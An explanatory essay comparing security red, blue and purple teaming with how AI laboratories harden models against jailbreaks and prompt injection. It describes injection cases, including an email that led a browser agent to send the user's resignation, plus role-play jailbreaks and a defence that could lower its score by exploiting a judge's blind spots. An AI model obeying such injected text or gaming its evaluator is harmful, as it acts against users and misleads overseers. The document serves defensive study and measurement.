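# Attacker-defender feedback loops in AI model hardening: robust fixes or overfitting to known attacks?

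## What is an attacker-defender feedback loop, and what could go wrong with it?

An attacker-defender feedback loop is a way to make a computer system safer by attacking it on purpose. An attacker searches for inputs that make the system fail, a defender changes the system so that those inputs no longer work, and the attacker searches again. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use this method to harden their products. Hardening means changing a model, or the filters and monitors around it, so that attacks succeed less often.

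Developers rely on the loop because they have no general way to prove a language model safe. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew on several years of attacking Microsoft's AI products and concluded that the work of securing such systems will never be complete. The realistic aim, as elsewhere in computer security, is to make an attack cost more than it brings in. But a defender who keeps patching against one attacker may end up with a model that withstands that attacker and not much else. This is a form of overfitting, in which a rule fits known cases so closely that it fails on new ones.

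### Red, blue and purple teams

The terms "red team" and "blue team" come from computer security. A red team is a group of people, or nowadays a program, that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. The blue team defends the system by preventing, detecting and responding to attacks. In an AI company, the people who train the model and build its safeguards act as the blue team. The two teams oppose each other only during the exercise. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the red team's objective as better security for the owner.

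In purple teaming, the red and blue teams work together openly and use each attack immediately to improve the defence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs simulated attacks on banks and other financial firms, separates purple teaming from the main test, during which the blue team must not know that a test is under way. The Commission reasons that staff who expect an attack are more alert than usual, which would alter the result.

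### Attacks, and how testers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Suppose a cinema chain's chatbot is trained never to reveal how a film ends. It refuses when a customer asks for the ending directly, but reveals it when the customer asks for a bedtime story in which a grandmother remembers the last scene.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party and the user is often the victim. For example, someone could post a film review that includes an instruction for AI assistants to recommend the large popcorn. A customer who asks a chatbot to summarise the reviews then gets an advertisement for popcorn. This works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel (NIST, 2025). An attack can do more harm when the model can act. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas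 against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test against the company's browser agent, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. The attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed the instructions in it and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack reaches its goal. If 30 of 100 bedtime-story prompts extract an ending, the rate is 30%. The rate depends on what counts as one case. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that published rates generally give the share of *goals* that an attacker reached, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. They re-examined a comparison that had scored one jailbreak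 method at 89% and a rival at 31%, but had given the first method 392 responses per request in which to succeed once and the rival only one.

Repetition alone can produce a gap of that size. If each try works with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try therefore has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reported the effect on a smaller scale in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The average success rate over five prompt-injection tasks rose from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25.

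Testers also have to choose which attacks to count. A static attack set is a fixed collection gathered before the defence is tested, such as 100 spoiler prompts saved from last year. An adaptive attack is one that an attacker designs or optimises against the particular defence being tested. For example, an attacker might notice that the cinema's filter blocks the word "ending" and ask about "the final ten minutes" instead. A held-out attack is one that the defender keeps out of training to test whether a fix generalises. The cinema might train on 80 of its saved prompts and test on the other 20. The difficulty of this test depends on the split. If a chatbot has trained on 80 grandmother stories, 20 more are a mild test, but 20 prompts in Welsh might be a severe one.

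### The loop in four steps

1. Find a failure: an input that makes the model do what it should not.
2. Change the model or its safeguards so that the input no longer works.
3. Test again.
4. Search for the next failure, now against the changed system.

OpenAI describes using this loop to harden its browser agent. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward when an attack succeeds. It drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which plays out how the browser agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises its draft and repeats this several times before committing to a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently defeat it, which is called adversarial training, and uses the same records to adjust the monitoring and standing instructions around the model. A round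 in December 2025 produced a new version of the agent, which OpenAI released to every user of the browser. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker that the company has since built along similar lines. It trains by self-play, in which the attacker and defender learn at the same time by competing against each other.

Bullwinkel and colleagues call the same routine a break-fix cycle. Microsoft ran several rounds of it on its Phi-3 language models, covering many kinds of harm. Another reason to run more than one round, they write, is that a repair may create a new vulnerability.

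Much depends on step three. Rerunning the attacks that prompted the fix takes little effort, and a team has to do it to know whether the patch works at all. But because the defender built the patch for those attacks, passing them is weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

### How closely the two sides are tied

Loops differ in their coupling, or how closely the attacker and defender are connected. Coupling covers what information each side has about the other, how soon a finding leads to a fix, and whether the two sides share goals and judges.

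NIST's taxonomy classifies attackers by how much they know about the system, from white-box attackers, who have full knowledge, including the model's internal parameters, to black-box attackers, who have minimal knowledge. OpenAI gives its automated attacker access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders never see, and counts this as an advantage over real adversaries. Defenders also vary in how much they know about the attacker. A defender may receive only a list of successful attacks, or may watch the attacker at work and learn which near misses came before each success.

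OpenAI says it aims to find attacks earlier and ship fixes faster, "continuously tightening the loop". The delay is much longer in the financial tests under the European Commission's regulation, where the covert attack phase should last at least twelve weeks and the red and blue teams replay the attack together only afterwards.

Attackers and defenders can have separate goals even within one company. At Microsoft, the AI red team identifies risks and the product teams fix them. The goals of outside testers and developers can also merge. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of how organisations run AI red teaming, found that testers often negotiate their plans with developers and clients, whose priorities then limit the scope of testing, particularly when the testers come from outside.

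A judge, in this field, is the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Sharing one is convenient, since the same program can reward the attacker during training, reward the defender for resisting and score the final test. The danger is that its mistakes then enter all three. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

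where α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their worked example two systems are equally vulnerable, each with a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. It makes different kinds of mistake on each, though, and the measured rates come out at 46% and 60%. A defender that trains against such a judge could in principle lower its score by moving into the judge's blind spots, with no change in α.

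The three parts can vary separately. A company could show its attackers everything and still take half a year to act on what they find, or it could patch within hours of reports from outsiders who saw only the public product. Below, "close coupling" means a good view, a short delay and shared goals or judges. When an experiment varies only one of these, its result applies only to that one.

### Two expectations

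Close coupling may produce robust fixes because it lets the defender find causes sooner. The cinema's developers, given only the text of the grandmother prompt, might block stories about grandmothers. If they can watch the attack unfold, they may notice that the chatbot exempts anything labelled as fiction from its rule, and they can remove the exemption. *Detection Alchemy*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, argues much the same from experience. It says that red and blue teams tend to work in silos, and that defenders often write alarm rules with little knowledge of real attack technique and never test them in the environment they are meant to protect. When the attack runs live in front of the defenders, they find out at once whether the alarm goes off. OpenAI makes a similar case for its own loop. Both accounts show why coupling might work, but they are weak evidence that it does,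 because TrustedSec sells such exercises and OpenAI was describing its own product.

The rival expectation is that close coupling produces overfitting to known attacks. The defender learns to recognise the framings this attacker uses most, and the attacker is rewarded for whatever still works on this defender, so it has little incentive to explore anything else. The measured attack success rate falls each round, but an outsider with a different style can still succeed.

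*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to take the risk of overfitting seriously. It tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The paper argues that existing static sets of attacks are so small that defences overfit to them, and that real attacks will always differ from those in the sets. The training-based defences it broke had learned from attacks prepared in advance, which is only a loose feedback loop, so the results don't settle whether close coupling works. The paper also notes that in image recognition, the training that brought meaningful robustness was the kind that searches for new attacks as it runs, and that the robustness was to the kinds of attack used in that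 search. Close coupling supplies new attacks, but the two expectations differ on whether their range is wide enough.

Suppose a cinema chain trains its chatbot to resist 100 known attacks that trick it into revealing spoilers. When the chain tests the chatbot again, 5 of the 100 still succeed. A new attacker then writes 100 variants with the same aim, some phrased as crossword clues and some as questions from a worried parent, and 60 of those succeed.

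| Invented example, after the fix | Known attacks that succeed | New variants that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The fix reached the cause | 5 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| The fix matched the wording | 5 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Both rows have the same score in the left-hand column. A chatbot that could no longer be tricked by fictional framing would score 5 on the known attacks, and so would one that had only learned to be wary of prompts about grandmothers. A score of 5 is therefore no reason to prefer either explanation. Testing more of the same known attacks would make the score more precise but wouldn't help us decide between the two.

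The 60 successes are also inconclusive on their own, because the newcomer may simply be a better attacker. The missing control is to run the same 100 variants against the chatbot as it was before the fix, with the same judge and number of tries. If 62 succeed, the fix did almost nothing outside the training set, whereas if 95 succeed, it helped a fair amount, though far less than results on the known attacks suggest.

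Both patterns appear in real measurements. In work first published in January 2025, CAISI tested an agent running on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted existing prompt injections much better than its predecessor had. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on one sample of tasks and tried them on held-out tasks, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. Some of that gap may reflect narrow hardening and some the skill of the new attackers, but we can't tell from the two percentages how much each contributed. *GPT-Red* reports the opposite pattern. Stored attacks from the attacker's training were replayed against a range of OpenAI models, and they succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. This is progress against those attacks, and it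 corresponds to the left-hand column of the table.

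## How do red, blue and purple teams work in security, and do their fixes last?

Security teams had run attacker-defender loops for decades before anyone hardened a language model, with the two sides working anywhere from closely together to almost separately. There is also some evidence on whether their fixes held when real attackers returned.

### From war games to computer networks

Red and blue began as the colours of opposing sides in military exercises. Pentest Simplified's *red team*, which takes its history from Wikipedia, dates the term "red teaming" to the United States in the 1960s. The military sense is still broader than the security one. The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) describes Army red teaming as a general problem-solving method for reaching better decisions, and treats the blue team as optional. A red team in this sense might argue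 against a general's plan without ever breaking into anything.

These terms have a narrower meaning in computer security. In NIST's definitions, the *red team* emulates an adversary's attack to show both what an attack can do and what works for the defenders. The *blue team* defends over a significant period, in realistic operating conditions, and under rules that a neutral group helps to set. That group, the *White Team*, enforces the rules, scores the teams and resolves problems as they arise, so neither red nor blue judges its own work, though both may have the same employer.

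The meanings of the team colours have never been quite settled, and NIST's *Glossary* says that its entries are collected from many publications and are not "official" or "preferred" definitions. In TaoSecurity's blog post *Security Jersey Colors* (2007), a blue team surveys an organisation for vulnerabilities without facing an attacker, so an old report of a blue team finding weaknesses may well describe an audit. The post also treats red teaming as another name for penetration testing. The European Commission now distinguishes a penetration test, which looks for technical faults, often in a single system, from a red-team test, which follows a whole attack through an organisation's people, processes and technology.

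The term "purple team" came later, from mixing red and blue. Purple teaming is an activity that doesn't require a third group of staff. Usually the same attackers and defenders sit in one room, or join one call, and show each other their screens.

| Arrangement | Who knows about the attack | When defenders get feedback | Goal | Usual measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue team working alone | Nobody is staging one | After a real incident, if at all | Keep intruders out and catch those who get in | Incidents caught, time taken to respond |
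| Covert red-team test | A small control group | Weeks or months later | Find out how the defence performs unprepared | Targets reached, and whether anyone noticed |
| Purple exercise | Everyone taking part | Within minutes or hours | Improve particular defences | Techniques detected before and after |

The last column is a reason for caution when an organisation announces that it did well. A purple exercise usually tests techniques one at a time, so its score measures only how well the organisation handled the techniques on the list. A covert test covers one or a few routes through the organisation, and its result depends partly on the attackers' luck. A bank could detect nine in ten techniques on the purple team's list and still lose its customer database to a covert red team, and both results would be accurate.

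### A purple exercise, step by step

Purple teams often work from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders have used. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains it. One entry covers stealing login credentials from a Windows computer. When someone logs in, a Windows process called LSASS keeps proof of their identity in memory so they don't have to retype a password for every file server and printer. An intruder with administrator rights on the computer can read that memory. If someone from the IT department logged in there last week, the intruder may get credentials that work on many other machines.

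Suppose a bank runs this technique as a purple exercise.

1. The two teams agree on the technique, the computer and the time. They use a test workstation with an invented user.
2. At 10:14 the red team runs Mimikatz, a well-known program for extracting credentials, and reads the invented user's credentials out of memory.
3. The blue team looks at its alarm console and finds nothing.
4. The teams work out why. The computer might have recorded nothing, or recorded the event without sending it to the central system, or sent it to a system that had no rule for it. A rule might even have raised an alert that somebody switched off last spring because it was annoying. In this case the workstation keeps no record of one program opening another program's memory.
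5. The blue team turns on that logging, using a free Microsoft tool called Sysmon, and writes a detection rule.
6. At 11:40 the red team runs Mimikatz again. This time an alert appears.

The blue team would have had trouble with step four without the red team in the room. The red team can tell them the exact minute of the attack and what the attacker did, so they can search the logs for that minute and see that they are empty. In a written report three months later, the testers would say only that they had stolen credentials. By then the bank might have deleted the logs, and nobody would remember which computer was involved.

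But the blue team wrote its rule after seeing this attack, so the alert at 11:40 is weak evidence that the rule would work against any other. Whether it catches the next attack depends on what it looks for.

### Rules that recognise the tool and rules that recognise the theft

The quickest rule to write uses a file hash. A hash function turns a file into a short string of fixed length, and with a good one it is practically impossible to find two different files that give the same string. If the blue team puts the hash of this copy of Mimikatz on a blocklist, it will detect that copy every time and almost never flag a harmless program. But changing a single character in the file gives a completely different hash, so the attacker can evade the rule by recompiling the program, which takes about a minute.

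A rule could look for the program's name instead, but an attacker can evade it by renaming the file. A rule could also look for behaviour, such as an unfamiliar program opening the memory of LSASS with permission to read it, which doesn't depend on the program's name or author.

Here is what the bank might find if the red team went on to vary its attack.

| Invented example: what the red team runs | Rule on file hash | Rule on file name | Rule on behaviour |
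|---|---|---|---|
| The original program again | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| The same program, renamed | Alert | No alert | Alert |
| The program recompiled under its old name | No alert | Alert | Alert |
| A different program that reads the same memory | No alert | No alert | Alert |
| A program that steals passwords saved in the browser | No alert | No alert | No alert |

All three rules pass the test at 11:40, but the hash rule has overfitted, much like a cinema chatbot that has learned to treat mentions of grandmothers as suspicious. The bank can see this only in the rows below the first.

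In 2013, the security analyst David Bianco created a diagram called the "Pyramid of Pain", which ranks the signs defenders use to recognise an attacker by how hard they are for the attacker to change. File hashes are at the bottom because they are trivial to change. Above them are internet addresses, domain names, the traces an attack leaves on networks and computers, and the attacker's tools. At the top are tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning the attacker's way of working. These are the hardest to change because the attacker has to learn a new way of working, whereas they can quickly rent a new internet address.

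Bianco's pyramid is a practitioner's model that only ranks indicators by how hard they are for attackers to change. It doesn't measure how many months a behavioural rule will last, or whether the extra months are worth the extra work. Behavioural rules take more work because legitimate programs can also behave suspiciously. Antivirus software may read the memory of LSASS for legitimate reasons, so the bank's new rule will raise false alarms until the blue team adds exceptions. Attackers can then imitate the exempted programs. Hash rules rarely raise false alarms, which is one reason people keep writing them.

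Stealing browser passwords, the last row of the table, is a different technique and needs its own rule, not a better rule about LSASS. For the original theft, the bank can go further than detection. Newer versions of Windows can keep much of this credential material in an isolated area that even an administrator's programs can't read directly. If the bank switches this feature on, most of what the attacker wants is out of reach, and it matters less which program the attacker uses.

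Purple teaming makes it easy to fill in the table, because the attackers are still in the room and each variation takes minutes. But a team can just as easily stop after the first row, record the technique as "detected" and move on to the next entry in the catalogue. I expect this wherever a team reports its progress as the number of catalogue entries covered, because the first row is enough to count an entry as covered.

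### Why some tests stay secret

An alert helps only if someone acts on it. Suppose an intrusion takes five steps, and the bank's purple exercises show that its rules raise an alert on 60% of such steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%. If the people on shift follow up one alert in ten, each step has a 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%, chance of getting a response, and the chance of at least one response is 1 − 0.94^5, or about 27%.

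A purple exercise can measure the 60% but not the one in ten, because analysts who know the red team is at work will follow up everything. This is why the European Commission wants the main test kept secret. Firms have to restrict knowledge of it to a handful of people and, where possible, refer to it only by a code name.

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) notes that defenders who suspect a test may stray from their normal procedures, which makes the exercise less realistic and less instructive. But if defenders believe the attack is real, they may shut down a critical system to contain it, or call the police.

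A company's own red team could attack without warning and still share the blue team's assumptions about which systems matter. The European regulation therefore requires an outside firm to supply the threat intelligence, which is research into who might attack the bank and how. That firm cannot do defensive work for the bank at the same time if this would create a conflict of interest. Banks may use their own staff as attackers under certain conditions, but they must use external testers at least every third test.

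Covert tests run on live systems and can break them. They are also slow and expensive, so they are rare, and each one samples only a few attack routes. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes the exercise as a comprehensive assessment of an organisation's security, which seems too generous. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) calls its own tests snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments.

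The framework also gives up some realism to get more out of each test. If the attackers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the defences behind the one that stopped them. The bank may also give them information about itself in advance. According to the ECB, experience shows that banks that share more relevant information gain more from the test, though it should be information that an advanced attacker could have found with more time and fewer ethical constraints. So even in a covert test, the attackers can know a good deal about the defenders, who know nothing about the attackers.

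### How Europe orders the two phases

European financial regulators use both arrangements, one after the other. The ECB published TIBER-EU, its framework for red-team tests based on threat intelligence, in 2018 and revised it in January 2025. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on the computer security of financial firms, has applied since the same month and requires such tests at firms that the authorities select. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) describes TIBER-EU as guidance on how to meet the legal requirements in DORA and the Commission's regulation.

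The testing obligation applies mainly to firms whose failure would hurt others: systemically important banks, clearing houses, the largest trading venues and insurers, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. These firms must normally run a test at least once every three years, but an authority can excuse a firm if its risk doesn't justify a test.

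1. **Preparation.** The firm appoints a small control team, which manages the test in secret. It has six months from the authority's notice to submit a document setting out which functions the attackers will target.
2. **Threat intelligence.** The outside provider studies the firm, typically for about four weeks, and proposes scenarios. The head of the control team picks at least three. No more than one may depart from the known threats, for example to try out an attack that nobody has seen yet.
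3. **Covert attack.** The red team attacks live systems for at least twelve weeks and reports to the control team every week.
4. **Replay and purple exercise.** The control team tells the blue team what has happened. The red team has four weeks to write its report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the blue team must write its own, and the two sides must replay their moves together and hold a purple exercise.
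5. **Repair plan.** Once the authority has confirmed that both reports are complete, the firm has eight weeks to submit a plan. For every finding it must include a root cause analysis and name the staff responsible for the repair.

The purple exercise used to be optional, but the 2025 revision made it mandatory, in line with the DORA standards, according to an ECB notice. During the covert attack phase, a firm may use only "limited" purple teaming, as a last resort when the test could not otherwise continue, and only with the authority's approval.

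One form of purple teaming is called catch-and-release. If the defenders keep catching the red team near the end of a test, the control team can tell them about the test. The defenders then report each detection to the red team, which confirms whether it caused the activity, and they release the blocked account or computer so that the attack can continue. In its guidance, the ECB prefers that the red team pause for a while and then try something else, and it describes reusing already detected routes after a pause as a common mistake.

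It makes sense to run the covert test before the purple exercise, because the exercise reveals the attack to the blue team. But this order causes delay. If the red team exploits a weakness in its first week, eleven more weeks may pass before the blue team hears of it, and another ten before the two teams go through it together. For critical vulnerabilities, the ECB allows the control team to start repairs during the test, provided that it keeps the test secret.

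The purple phase also goes beyond rerunning the attack. The ECB wants the teams to discuss what else the attackers could have done, how the defenders might have responded, and extreme but plausible scenarios. That is a sensible guard against writing a rule that stops only one tool. But the repair plan doesn't have to include an attack on the repaired system or on variants of the original weakness. DORA does require firms to have an internal method of checking that they have fully dealt with the weaknesses they find, but it lets them choose the method. The next independent attack may be three years away and use different scenarios, and TIBER-EU tests have no pass mark. Firms learn a lot from these tests but get little data on whether their previous repairs worked.

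### Penetrate and patch

For that kind of data we have to turn to software, where attackers come back constantly and researchers sometimes keep count.

In the 1970s the US military sent "tiger teams" to break into its shared computers, and they generally succeeded. Engineers would close the holes, and another team would find more. Critics came to call this routine "penetrate and patch". Gary McGraw, a software security researcher, argued in a 1998 article that developers should scrap it. They can only patch the problems they know about, he wrote, and patches written in a hurry often introduce new ones. He added that many patches treat a symptom and leave its cause in place, and that many users never install them. Marcus Ranum, who built some of the early commercial firewalls, put the practice on his 2005 list of the six dumbest ideas in computer security. He argued that if it worked, Internet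 Explorer would have had no security bugs left by then.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. A tester finds ten at random, and the developer patches them. An attacker, searching separately, also finds ten at random. On average, only one of the attacker's ten will have been patched (10 × 10 / 100), so nine still work. In practice, testers and attackers both tend to find the easy flaws first, so their findings overlap more and patching helps more than this example suggests.

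Now suppose that the 100 flaws come from 20 underlying mistakes, with five flaws each. Ten random flaws will involve about eight of the mistakes. A developer who corrects those mistakes, rather than only the reported flaws, removes about 42 flaws using the same ten reports. So the result of penetrating and patching depends a great deal on how many related flaws each patch removes. Of McGraw's complaints, the one about symptoms matters most for overfitting, and we can partly check it.

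### What Project Zero counted

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software. It also tracks zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Its researchers ask whether each one is new or a variant of an older flaw.

Stone (2022) counted 18 zero-days that attackers had used in 2022 by 15 June, and at least nine were variants of previously patched flaws. Four of them were variants of zero-days from 2021, so attackers had returned within about a year, according to SC Media's *2022 zero days dominated by old vulnerability variants* (2022). One was Follina, a Windows flaw related to an earlier one in Microsoft's MSHTML browser component. For the whole year, 17 of 41 zero-days were variants, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*. In a separate post, Stone (2022) puts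 the share for 2020 at 25%.

| Period | Exploited zero-days counted | Variants of earlier flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

Some of these fixes look like overfitting, as the hash rule did. Stone found that the makers had patched one Windows flaw and one Chrome flaw by blocking the path the sample exploit took without correcting the cause, and attackers reached the same weakness by another path.

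Some fixes are complete but later undone. Apple fully fixed a flaw in its Safari browser in 2013, but a large reorganisation of the code brought it back in 2016, and it turned up in real attacks in 2022. Testing each new version against the old attack would probably have caught it. The counts include both narrow patches and reintroduced flaws under "variant", so they overstate how often a patch was too narrow.

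These figures also don't measure how often patches fail. The 41% is a share of *exploited zero-days*, while a failure rate would be a share of *patches*. If software makers had issued 5,000 security patches in the period (an invented number) and 17 of the flaws behind them came back as exploited variants, the failure rate by this measure would be about a third of one percent, which is compatible with the 41%. Most patches might hold, or most might have holes that no attacker has looked for.

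Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, explains the variants by saying that attackers take the path of least resistance. They can learn from a patch where a weakness was, and checking whether the repair is complete may be easier than finding a new flaw. Stone is right that more thorough repairs could have prevented at least half of the *flaws* used in early 2022 from being exploitable. But they would not have prevented half of the attacks, or not for long, because some of the attackers would have turned to something else. That would have taken them more time and money, which is still a gain because the aim is to make attacks expensive.

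The counts include only attacks that somebody detected and made public. Defenders know where the old flaws were and may watch those places more closely, which would inflate the share of variants. But researchers may also fail to recognise some attacks as variants, which is presumably why Stone wrote "at least". The total also depends on detection and disclosure. It fell from 69 in 2021 to 41 in 2022, and The Record's *Google* quotes Stone's warning that the drop is less of a clear win than it seems.

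The trend is weak evidence too. If we treat each year as a sample of what attackers might have done, the 95% range is roughly 12% to 45% for 2020 and 28% to 57% for 2022. These ranges overlap enough that the rise could be due to chance. The definition also changes slightly between the reports, from variants of "disclosed" flaws to variants of "patched" flaws.

The remaining finding is fairly modest, but I think it is solid enough to matter here. Professional developers who had their own source code and a working example of an attack sometimes blocked that example without fixing the underlying flaw, and real attackers noticed.

 

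Project Zero's counts don't show whether closer cooperation between the finder and the developer would have helped. In some of these cases the developer may have had only a bug report and a sample exploit, and in others a long conversation with the finder, but the counts don't separate the two. A fairer test would take a few hundred patches at random, record how closely the finder and the developer worked together on each, and pay researchers who had no part in the patch to look for a way around it.

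## How do AI laboratories connect attackers to defenders?

Several AI laboratories have described how they attack their own models and fix the weaknesses they find. OpenAI's loop for its Atlas browser agent is the closest to a purple-team exercise.

### OpenAI's Atlas loop

OpenAI builds the attacker in this loop from its most capable language models, so the attacker should improve as those models do. Reinforcement learning suits this attacker because an attack may take dozens of steps, and it becomes clear whether the attack worked only at the end. Most earlier automated red teaming looked for simpler failures, such as a model printing a particular phrase or taking one wrong action.

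The resignation email attack might have developed as follows. The steps and the ending come from OpenAI, but the failed first draft is invented.

1. The attacker writes an email that tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.
2. The simulator plays out how the agent would respond to this email while drafting an out-of-office reply, and returns its record.
3. The record shows that the agent dismissed the email as a scam because of its opening line. The attacker rewrites that line and runs the simulator again. A bare "failed" would not have told it which line to change.
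4. After several revisions the attacker commits to a final version, and this one works. The agent never writes the out-of-office reply.
5. OpenAI uses the successful attack to retrain the agent and adjust the safeguards around it.

Attacks by real criminals can enter the loop too. OpenAI says it can imitate the techniques it sees outsiders using and train against those.

According to OpenAI, the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. This is some evidence that an automated attacker can do more than repeat what people already know. But the announcement doesn't include attack success rates from before or after the December update, for old or new attacks, so Atlas could belong in either row of the cinema table.

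OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had issued a similar warning earlier that month, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*, and advised organisations to limit the damage an attack can do. Atlas has some features for this. The agent should ask for confirmation before it sends an email or buys something, and users can keep it logged out of sites it doesn't need. A user who reads the confirmation request has a chance to stop the resignation letter even if the training failed.

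### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft used a slower loop for Phi-3, a family of language models, some small enough to run on a phone. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes five stages. The training team assembled examples of safe behaviour, trained the model on them, and ran benchmarks to choose release candidates. A separate red team then attacked the candidates, and the weaknesses it found guided the next round of training.

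The red team posed as two kinds of user. The "low-skilled adversary" simply asked for harmful content, in one message or over a conversation. The "intermediate adversary" used published jailbreaks, disguised requests with simple codes, or began with innocent questions and escalated gradually. The team worked independently of the trainers and took its list of harms from a company-wide standard, so its tests did not necessarily cover the same harms as the training data.

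After several rounds, the models produced an average of 75% less harmful content on prompts that the red team had used. This is weak evidence that the fixes are robust, because the trainers had built some of their data in response to that team's reports. The 75% is also relative to versions of the models with no safety training, so part of the drop must come from ordinary safety training on public datasets, which would have helped without a red team. Microsoft says that repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round of training typically can, but testing that would require comparing the same model after one round and after several.

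The red team later tested Phi-3.5-MoE, a successor with better multilingual support, in English, Spanish, Dutch and Chinese. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks in all four languages. But when testers drew it into role-play over several messages, it produced violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in every language, including English. The model may be overfitted to known attacks, or role-play may be harder to resist.

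Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a two-week red-team attack on phi-4, which led to further rounds of safety training. The red team also tried strings of characters that an algorithm had optimised to make phi-3-medium comply with harmful requests, but these did not work on phi-4. Because the strings were tailored to a different model, this result is only weak evidence of how phi-4 would fare against strings tailored to it.

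### Meta's purple label

In December 2023, Meta launched Purple Llama for developers who build on its Llama models. The name refers to purple teaming, the security practice of combining attack and defence. Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) says developers need both. The release included tests of whether a model suggests insecure code or helps with cyberattacks, and Llama Guard, a model that screens another model's inputs and outputs.

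A purple team could use these tools, but Meta did not set one up by releasing them. It trained Llama Guard on a mix of public datasets, and the release includes no way to use successful attacks to improve the filter, so each developer would have to build that. The software developer Simon Willison had a more basic complaint in *Announcing Purple Llama*: the launch materials mentioned prompt injection only once and defined it wrongly.

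Meta has since hired people who work on both attack and defense. In June 2026, three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that sells automated red teaming and guardrails, were joining Meta with other members of their team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026).

### Anthropic's several attackers

Anthropic divides the attacking among several groups. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's testing from September, describes them most fully.

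One in-house attacker at Anthropic is a language model without safeguards, prompted to behave like a human red teamer. It can call the target model up to 400 times. It is notified when a safeguard blocks it, and it can rewind to an earlier point and try another approach. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting the files in a test directory, and a second program checks whether the goal was met. This check is harder to fool than one that judges whether the model's answer sounds harmful.

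Anthropic also pays outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and accepted none of them as a break of Fable 5.1 alone. It decided that one was permitted work on patching a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of these ten sessions produced a working exploit, but a weaker model supplied the critical steps in each. Anthropic's assessment may be right, but it was judging its own defenses.

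A third attacker is Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan that draws on techniques from public attack contests and learns from its own attempts. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer ones with 200 attempts per scenario. Against Claude Opus 5, 2.68% of attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of its attempts succeeded against the same model in the same 40 scenarios. The first success rate was low largely because the attacker was weaker.

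The stronger Shade also revealed that a safeguard against malicious users had exposed ordinary users to a model that was easier to hijack. Fable 5.1 has a classifier, a program that sorts requests, to catch people who want help with hacking. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. In the Shade test, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and every successful attack came through it. None succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

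The comparison between the two models isn't entirely fair, because the classifier decided which requests each received, and the easier attacks may have gone to Opus 4.8. But a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed the problem. The September card was the first in which all of Anthropic's prompt-injection tests included the switch to an older model.

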